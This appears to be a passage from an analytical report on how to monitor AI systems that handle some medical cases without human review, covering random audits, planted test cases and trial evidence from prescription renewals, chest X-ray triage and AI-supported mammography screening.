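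The harm may also surface somewhere else. A patient whose blood thinner causes a bleed goes to a hospital, and the hospital may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must report harm from a renewal if the company "becomes aware" of it. The duty is reasonable, but it doesn't require Doctronic to look for harm, so a month without reports could mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody told the company.

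### Groups that the average hides

The 20 gate misses may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 370 of the admitted patients have not had a blood test for years, and 15 of the 20 gate misses are among them. About 4% of that group is high-risk, compared with 0.07% of the other 7,000 admitted patients, so the average of 0.27% does not reflect the risk in either group.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen gaps between groups. In one of their five datasets, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no drain, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

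Abstention should help when the model is unsure, but the model is often confident that these patients are healthy. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab report that abstention did not appreciably improve accuracy for them. The test exaggerates how misleading a drain would be in practice, because the researchers selected the X-rays so that drains and fluid appeared together even more often than in the original collection.

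The other datasets also showed gaps in accuracy between groups. In a task about how pairs of sentences relate, Jones and colleagues let the model skip half of the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model skipped more cases.

Jones and colleagues use the *margin* to explain how a stricter confidence threshold can lower a group's accuracy. The margin is the model's confidence in an answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, both right and wrong. If a group has more confident errors than confident correct answers, most of the remaining answers are wrong.

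Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, and the margins in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The operators set the threshold at one standard deviation from zero.

| | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 98% | 62% |
| Second group | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The accuracy gap grows from 50 to 66 percentage points. If the first group is much larger, overall accuracy still rises. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many similar distributions, a stricter threshold helps a group if the model is right on that group at least half the time when it never abstains, and hurts it otherwise.

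They also found that training the model to minimise error in whichever group is doing worst is a partial remedy. Accuracy becomes more equal across groups before the model abstains on any cases, and abstaining below a threshold then improves accuracy in every group. But the developers have to know the relevant groups in advance and label the training data by group, and they may not have thought to label patients by the date of their last blood test.

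Operators can compare coverage between groups from their own records, but they need outcomes to compare error rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. Its predictions could reveal some disparities, although a model trained on examined patients may be least reliable for those nobody examined.

### Random audits and the German tax code

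A random audit can catch failures among cases that look safe. German law requires such audits for automated tax assessment, which *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* dates to an act in force since January 2017. A filter sends risky returns to officials, and software can assess the rest without an official reading them. The filter's technical details are secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it for blind spots.

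Section 88(5) of the *Abgabenordnung*, the German tax code, requires such a system to select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full, including points the filter did not flag. The code does not set a percentage. Rhineland-Palatinate, which has more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, first selected 3% of cases and later 2%, the rate in the other states.

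A random sample also lets operators test whether the filter works at all. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the federal parliament that the filter should pick out more faulty returns than random selection would. The gate in the renewal example would pass this test easily, since 6.8% of the requests it refers are high-risk, compared with 2% of all requests.

The rule has not worked as intended. For *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the state's court of audit, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found faults in how officials had handled 293 of them (60%). On balance, the tax offices had set taxes more than €175,000 too low. Officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones and investigated the facts in only one case in five. They often skipped simple checks, such as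 how far a taxpayer lived from work, even when a claim looked doubtful.

The 60% includes cases in which officials merely failed to clarify the facts, so the tax may have been right in some of them. The state tax office said that officials had handled most of the cases before it trained staff on the new rule, and that results had since improved. But courts of audit in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems. Poor checks also affect the filters, because working groups of the federal and state governments rely mostly on the random cases to judge and adjust them. If officials overlook an error in a random case, the filter appears to have been correct in not flagging it.

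The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz recommended that officials request the necessary documents, not ignore small errors, and stop accepting claims merely because they sound plausible. It also suggested having a manager sign off on each randomly selected case. Extra supervision may not be enough, though. According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, the Bavarian court of audit, Bavaria's finance ministry considered special quality teams but dropped the idea in 2022 because no state had evidence that they improved the work.

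Even perfect auditors need a large sample. Suppose a service admits 10,000 cases and one in 1,000 leads to harm. A 5% audit covers 500 cases, and the chance that it finds no harm is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 61%.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case, the auditors would have to review about 3,000.

Auditors can find more failures by looking for gate misses as well as harm, since a gate miss is a failure even if the patient was unharmed. In the renewal example, a 5% audit covers about 370 of the 7,370 admitted cases. If the AI harms 12 patients, the audit has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, but a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 gate misses. The table shows what the auditors might conclude about the gate, which actually catches 90% of high-risk requests.

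| Gate misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated gate misses in total | Estimated share of high-risk requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 82% |
| 3 | 6% | 60 | 75% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 80 or more | 69% or less |

One such audit is weak evidence, but repeated audits provide stronger evidence. If the service receives 10,000 requests a month, a year of 5% audits should find about 12 gate misses, provided the gate and the patients stay much the same. But if auditors recognise only half the gate misses they review, the chance that a single audit reports none rises from 36% to 60%.

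Auditors therefore need information that the gate didn't have, such as the patient's full medical record and a new blood test. Doing about 370 reviews takes a twentieth of the work that the gate saved, but the tests cost extra and some patients will refuse them. If those who refuse differ from the rest, the sample is no longer random.

Sometimes no test can establish the right answer afterwards. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases where the outcome is certain and experts' best guesses for the rest. Auditors could likewise report gate misses that a test confirmed separately from those that rest on a physician's opinion.

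A targeted audit can find far more gate misses than a random one if the operators know which group to check. Reviewing all 370 patients without a recent blood test would take about as much work as the 5% random audit and uncover 15 gate misses, while the random audit would uncover one on average. But it would miss the other five, and a targeted audit of the wrong group would find almost nothing, so some of the audit should stay random.

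### Other ways to find failures

Operators can plant hard cases, which are made-up requests whose danger they already know. Anthropic similarly planted dangerous commands to test its coding agent's classifier. Planted cases are a very efficient way to measure how the AI handles gate misses. If 20 planted requests get past the gate, an AI that errs on 10% of such cases will almost certainly make at most 6 errors, and one that errs on 60% will almost certainly make more. A random audit would take more than a year to collect 20 real gate misses.

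People have to invent planted cases, so these cases can test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, such as a known interaction that the AI should ask about. The operators also have to make sure that no pharmacy fills a prescription for an invented patient.

*Outcome linkage* connects the service's records to later hospital visits, test results and deaths. It can cover all 7,370 admitted cases, including harms the company would never hear about. But it is slow and needs access to sensitive data, and ordinary illness can hide the harm caused by the AI. If 1% of the patients would have gone to hospital anyway, that makes about 74 visits, and the AI would add either 2 or 12. The total could easily vary by 10 through chance alone. Counting a specific complication works much better. If 3 patients would have had a serious bleed anyway, the total would be either 5 or 15.

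A lack of bad news is also weaker evidence than a test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test for a blood clot, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. If researchers check abnormal results with a better test than they use for normal results, a scan can look more accurate than it is. Outcome linkage has the same bias if physicians examine the referred cases while operators only wait for news of the admitted ones.

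Operators can also send some admitted cases to human reviewers without telling them that the gate admitted the case or what the AI decided. This *blind review* prevents automation bias. If the operators choose the cases at random, it also gives a fair comparison between people and the AI on the same kind of case. However, the patients in the sample have to wait for a physician, who needs more information than the AI's interview notes.

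*Near-miss reporting* collects mistakes that somebody caught before they did harm, such as when a pharmacist notices that a renewed drug clashes with another prescription. These reports are inexpensive to collect and, unlike a count of hospital visits, often show how a mistake happened. They don't give a failure rate, because their number depends on how willing people are to file them. A rise could mean that the AI has got worse or that pharmacists have become more alert. Near-miss reports also omit failures that nobody could see in time, which are the kind that tend to remain among the cases a gate admits.

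### Whether people would notice more

Supporters of gating can fairly object that people miss failures too. The German officials overlooked problems in cases that the law required them to examine fully. Clinicians often renew prescriptions on little information, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out, and many never learn what happened next. Selective labels made human decisions hard to judge before anyone used AI to make them.

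Software has some advantages over doctors, whose memories can't be searched for past mistakes. Doctronic has to log every decision point, so once someone discovers a mistake, the company can search all earlier renewals for the same pattern and correct the system for everyone.

But the objection does not show that P5 holds. If people also miss failures, the AI has a lower standard to meet, but its operators still don't know whether it meets it. Doctors also differ in what they overlook, so a patient who sees another doctor next time gets a partly independent check. An AI that overlooks a problem will probably repeat the error at every renewal and for every similar patient, so an unnoticed failure can affect many more cases.

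Suppose doctors would have wrongly renewed 6 of the 20 prescriptions the gate wrongly admitted. The AI is safer than the doctors on these cases if it harms 2 patients and more dangerous if it harms 12. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes comparing models with people using differences among human decision-makers, but a single gate that treats every case alike creates no such differences. With blind review of 5% of admitted cases, doctors would see only about one wrongly admitted case per 10,000 requests, so the service would need about 200,000 requests to see how they handle 20. Giving doctors and the AI the same planted cases would give a first answer much sooner, at least for dangers the designers know about.

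## Evidence from medical imaging, for admitted and referred cases

Hospitals keep their X-rays and mammograms, so a radiologist can reread an image after an AI has classified it. This makes imaging better than prescription renewals for measuring how well eligibility gating works. In most designs, the AI's own score determines which images it handles alone. If the score is low enough, the AI reports the image as normal without anyone looking at it, and radiologists read the rest.

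With a gate like this, the AI calls every admitted image normal, so it misses every abnormality they contain, while a radiologist might notice some. The harm from missed disease per admitted case (*a* in the safety inequality) is therefore at least as high as when people read the same images (*a*₀). Gating can still be safer overall if it spares healthy people false alarms, shortens waits or leads to better reading of the referred images. Whether it is safer therefore depends heavily on P6, which requires people to handle referred cases at least as well as before.

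### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Coverage ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The pooled *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal X-rays that the AI flagged, was 97.8%. The reviewers consider such systems ready for clinical use, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Several of the reviewers also ran the large Moscow study that they favour.

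High sensitivity does not guarantee that few admitted films are abnormal. The table uses the review's counts for six of the studies.

| Source of the films | Share of all films that were abnormal | Coverage | Sensitivity | Share of admitted films that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
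| Health screening, South Korea | 11% | 42.9% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 13% | 53.0% | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Hospital, Singapore | 61% | 28.6% | 97.6% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 72% | 8.5% | 99.1% | 7.7% |

The Danish gate had the highest sensitivity, but its admitted films were the most likely to be abnormal, because most of the patients were ill and the gate admitted few normal films. The Indian gate missed a third of the abnormal films, but only one in 1,000 of its admitted films was abnormal, because it admitted nearly everyone from a group in which only three films in 1,000 were abnormal. A low selective risk can therefore result more from a healthy population than from a good gate.

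The Danish gate covered 8.5% of all films. The review gives its coverage as 28%, which is the share of normal films it admitted. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the original study, reports that these normal films made up 7.8% of the total. The other films admitted were 10 abnormal ones, only one of which had a critical finding. The AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal films and 99.8% of critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the hospitals' own radiology reports. But it reached these rates by also flagging 72% of normal films, which no radiologist could do in practice.

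In Moscow, the AI sorted 575,549 films from preventive check-ups and admitted 54.8% of them. Vasilev reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of all cases, which is about 290 films, or one in 1,100 admitted films. The review also reports no false alarms among the 260,058 referred films, probably because it counts every referred film as abnormal. That would make 45% of all the films abnormal, although the review gives the usual range as 1 to 20%. If only 10% were abnormal, the AI's sensitivity would be 99.5% instead of 99.9%, and more than three-quarters of the films it referred would be normal.

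Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested an AI at five UK National Health Service hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the AI scored each film but its results did not affect care. Over 12 months it classed 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal, a coverage of 20%. Experts reviewed the films on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI, most of which involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

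Those 31 misses are 0.05% of all films, the same rate as in Moscow. But the NHS gate admitted far fewer films, so its rate per admitted film was 0.25%, nearly three times Moscow's. Dividing misses by all films makes a gate look safer the fewer films it admits.

### Equal numbers of errors, unequal harm

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a Danish study led by Louis Plesner, tested several thresholds on the same 1,961 films. Two chest radiologists who could not see the AI's output judged 1,231 of them abnormal. These results are calculated from the published percentages, with the number of abnormal films admitted rounded.

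| Sensitivity | Films admitted | Coverage | Abnormal films admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 180 | 9% | 1 |
| 99.0% | 356 | 18% | 12 |
| 98.0% | 410 | 21% | 25 |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% admits only about 54 more films, and about a quarter of those are abnormal.

The researchers also compared the severity of mistakes by the AI and by radiologists. They set the AI's threshold so that it missed 158 abnormal films, the same number as the original radiology reports. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the report. A miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or asked for follow-up imaging. The AI had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14.

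The AI needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to have no more critical misses than the reports. At that sensitivity, it would miss about 57 abnormal films instead of 158. An AI that makes as many errors as a radiologist can therefore do more harm.

Plesner suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that the AI's mistakes were worse because the AI, unlike radiologists, does not take the patient's situation into account. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A gate that uses only the image can correctly classify the X-ray as normal but wrongly treat the patient as low-risk.

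Doctors also disagree about what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues note that a normal film for a young, healthy patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. A company that counts harmless age-related changes as normal can admit more films than one that doesn't, so two gates' coverage figures are comparable only if both gates define normal the same way.

### How often radiologists miss findings

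In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used AI to look for mistakes in reports radiologists had already signed. At a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands, the software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software company picked out 47 as clinically relevant, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. These were 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four areas of dense lung tissue.

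The radiologists' 35 misses were about 0.14% of all films. Radiologists had called 16,414 of the films normal. If all 35 misses were among those, they missed something important in 0.21% of them, close to the AI's 0.25% in the NHS trial.

The comparison is unfair in both directions. The AI admitted only the fifth of films that it rated most clearly normal, and radiologists would probably have missed less on those than on the full range they have to report. But 0.21% probably understates human error, because the Dutch study could find only the mistakes that the software flagged, and the company's radiologist spent about three seconds on the average flagged film, without access to the patient's earlier images. Topff and colleagues cite two other studies that found relevant missed abnormalities in 2.4% and 11.3% of films that radiologists had reported as normal. Estimates of the human miss rate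 on such films therefore differ by a factor of about 50.

The NHS figure covers abnormalities that the AI missed and radiologists reported, while the Dutch figure covers those that radiologists missed and the AI flagged. Neither includes anything that both missed, so the true rates are probably both higher. A fairer test would be a blind review of admitted films by several radiologists, with follow-up of the patients.

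### MASAI keeps a human reader

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

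In MASAI, a person read every mammogram, including the low-risk ones, so by this report's definition no case was admitted and coverage was zero. The trial tests whether AI can help radiologists and decide how many of them should read each image. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI in a similar way since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

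Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false positives were about equally common in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

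The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the control group's 262. But the number of cancers diagnosed later fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

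### AITIC removes the reader

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the Spanish trial AITIC, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a gate in practice by applying two strategies to the same 31,301 examinations in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classed those scoring 1 to 7 as normal, with no radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

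The gate admitted 19,917 examinations (63.6% coverage). The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. Both strategies covered every woman, so the published counts also show where the difference arose.

| Cancers found | Admitted examinations | Referred examinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 11 | 187 | 198 |
| AI strategy | 0 | 228 | 228 |
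| Difference | −11 | +41 | +30 |

Removing the reader from admitted examinations left 11 cancers undetected, about one in 1,800. The AI strategy found more cancers overall only because radiologists with AI support found 41 more among the referred examinations. A screening programme could give radiologists AI support and still have people read the low-risk examinations. If people had also read those examinations and found the same 11 cancers, the total would have been 239.

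Nine of the 11 known missed cancers were in women screened by tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. The gate admitted about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, based on the workload figures for each method in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The known miss rate was about one per 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one per 5,000 for mammography. The gate may be worse at tomosynthesis, but radiologists may also see more on those images, in which case the ordinary mammograms could contain cancers that both strategies missed.

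The AI strategy also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%), about 220 additional women, of whom 30 had cancer. Allegretto writes that the recall rate met the trial's non-inferiority standard, but that standard allowed a relative increase of 5% and the actual increase was 14.8%. The effect of AI on recalls varies between programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, found that recalls fell in a Danish programme and rose in a Spanish one, and attributes such differences to where operators set the threshold and how they settle disagreements.

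### Interval cancers as a delayed check

AITIC could report the 11 cancers only because radiologists read the admitted examinations anyway. Once a programme stops having radiologists read them, its main check is the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. A woman may find a lump herself, for instance, and go to a doctor. Counting these cancers is a form of outcome linkage, and it works even if nobody looked at the mammogram.

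Not every interval cancer is a gate miss. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer.

| What the earlier image showed | Women |
|---|---|
| A cancer that the readers should have caught | 8 |
| Small but significant signs | 10 |
| Small signs that were not specific to cancer | 9 |
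| Nothing suspicious | 19 |

Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, likewise found visible signs in only 37 of 119 cases. The other cancers may have been too small to see or have developed later. Cancers that developed later would be examples of risk drift, which a better reading of the first image could not prevent but an earlier repeat screening might catch.

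According to ecancer, readers could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers at the earlier screening. If so, even perfect reading would reduce interval cancers by no more than that, and MASAI's 12% reduction, if real, would be around half of what is possible.

The number of interval cancers can also understate how many cancers the gate misses. A slow-growing cancer that the gate misses may not cause symptoms before the next screening, and if radiologists find it then, it counts as a success of screening.

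An AI can be very good at finding the cancers that radiologists find and much worse at finding the ones they miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI to past examinations in Norway. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, which suggests that a gate could safely admit most women. But a gate that admitted the lowest-scoring 90% would have let through 7% of the cancers detected at screening and 62% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one.

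Many of those interval cancers were probably invisible at the time, so not all of the 62% are errors by the AI. But a company that tested its gate only against radiologists' findings would miss this difference.

Some groups may be at higher risk of missed cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with previous breast surgery or biopsy marker clips. The AI gave a low score to eight of the 18 interval cancers in this group, and it marked the correct location in only three. An eligibility rule could refer all such women to radiologists, since their history is easy to check.

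Interval cancers are also too rare for a quick answer. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about 35 of AITIC's 19,917 admitted women would have an interval cancer within two years, and probably fewer, because they were selected for low risk. If the 11 missed cancers all surfaced in that time, the total would rise to about 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AITIC could not measure such a rise, because each woman had the benefit of both strategies. In MASAI, the comparison of interval cancers between low-risk and high-risk examinations was still under way in early 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

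### Approved gates

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the software does not report. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the certification as the first such clearance for breast screening. Vara supported its application with seven years of performance monitoring. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the company sets a threshold for each site and monitors daily performance and changes in equipment. Equipment changes can be a sign of distribution shift.

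The Lithuanian company Oxipit had earlier obtained certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. According to the company's own account, *Transforming radiology workflows*, Leiden University Medical Centre tested the software on about 20,000 films and found that it could report 15 to 20% of them as normal with 99.9% sensitivity. But the hospital has not let it report alone, because the rules there require a physician to validate the result. In the UK, automatic reporting is illegal because a human must sign off every X-ray report, Nash and colleagues explain. A hospital therefore may not be allowed to use a gate without a person, even if the company is certified to sell it.

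### What is left for radiologists

Current gates still send radiologists many normal images, whereas a gate that admitted every normal image would send them only images showing disease. In the NHS trial, about 53% of all films were normal, as were about 43% of the films the AI would have referred to radiologists. In AITIC, the share of examinations with a known cancer rose from 0.8% among all women to 2.1% among those referred, so radiologists still saw almost 50 women without cancer for each woman with it.

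However, a gate removes the images that look most clearly normal, so the normal images that remain are those with odd shadows, old scars or poor image quality. Nash and colleagues worry that this will make the work more tiring and increase errors. They also warn that radiologists who rarely see ordinary normal films may lose their sense of when to call a film normal, which could lead to more unnecessary tests.

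How tiring the work becomes depends on what managers do with the time saved. Suppose a gate admits 20% of films, and each takes half as long to read as one of the rest. Removing them cuts total reading time by 11%, but the remaining films take 11% longer on average than the original mix. A radiologist who must still read the same number of films per day will therefore have more work than before. Managers can avoid this by setting the workload by reading time instead of number of films.

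Vasilev and colleagues suggest the opposite, that radiologists who see almost only normal films may stop looking too soon and miss the rare abnormality. On this view, gating could make radiologists better at the referred cases, because disease is more common among them. Both effects are plausible. Boredom seems more likely to be a problem in mass screening, where almost everyone is healthy, and fatigue in a hospital where most films are already difficult.

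AITIC offers some evidence on P6. Among the referred examinations, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, and missed 13 that the standard strategy found. Two ordinary pairs of radiologists reading the same images would also have disagreed on some of these cancers, but a gap of 54 to 13 is too large to be mostly chance. So the AI strategy detected more cancers overall among the referred women, but it also led to more recalls.

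The trial's results don't show why, because three things changed at once. Radiologists received a list with more cancers in it, they knew the AI had given each examination a high score, and they could see the areas it had marked. A trial that referred the same cases but hid the AI's marks and scores from half of the radiologists could separate the effect of the gate from the effect of seeing the marks and scores. The benefit seems limited to ordinary mammograms, since detection in tomosynthesis hardly changed.

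The reason given for a referral probably affects how radiologists read the case. If they see a high risk score, they know there may be something to find, which would make them more careful but also more likely to recall a healthy woman. A message that the AI has abstained could have the opposite effect. In the abstention experiment mentioned at the start of this report, clinicians who received such a message missed more of what was there. A service that refers cases for both reasons could tell radiologists which one applies, or withhold the reason until they have made a first judgement.

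### Skills and training

Jia and colleagues' concern about trainees seeing too few simple cases also applies to radiology. Nash and colleagues point out that recognising a normal image is an essential skill, and that some consider it harder than recognising disease.

Nash and colleagues suggest remedies including more frequent breaks, teaching lists of normal films and sending a random selection of admitted films back to radiologists. Sending films back could give radiologists practice, help trainees learn and act as a random audit. It works best as a blind review.

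Returning 5% of the films that the AI admitted in the NHS trial would give each of the five sites about 10 films a month. That is hardly enough to maintain radiologists' skills, but at the trial's threshold they would still see thousands of other normal films each year. Loss of skill would become a more serious risk if hospitals loosened the gate until it admitted most normal films. Leiden is already studying how many more films it could classify as normal by accepting slightly lower sensitivity.

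### The price of one more reader

According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A gate that misses a few abnormalities could still prevent harm if radiologists used the time it saves to read urgent X-rays sooner.

By a rough estimate from AITIC, having one radiologist read each admitted examination, much as in MASAI for low-risk women, would have required 19,917 more readings and found at most 11 more cancers.

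| Part of the work | Readings | Cancers found | Readings per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything without AI | 62,602 | 198 | 316 |
| Two radiologists read referred examinations with AI | 22,768 | 228 | 100 |
| One radiologist also reads admitted examinations | 19,917 more | At most 11 more | At least 1,811 |

If a reading takes one minute, finding each additional cancer would take at least 30 hours of reading. Even with these readings, radiologists would do about a third less work than under the standard strategy, so a programme with enough staff could keep a human reader and still save time. The choice is harder for a programme that can't read all its mammograms promptly, because 30 hours spent on other patients might prevent more harm than finding one cancer earlier.

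For chest X-rays, the saving is smaller. Leiden handles 80 to 100 films a day at three to four minutes each, so admitting 15 to 20% of them would save between 36 and 80 minutes a day, and probably less, since normal films are quicker to read. Saving radiologists' time also doesn't necessarily shorten patients' waits. In the trial described in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, AI moved suspicious films to the front of the queue. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the AI and 46 without it, which was not a significant difference. If the delay lies in later steps, such as scans and biopsies, a hospital would gain more by moving staff to those steps than by reading X-rays faster.
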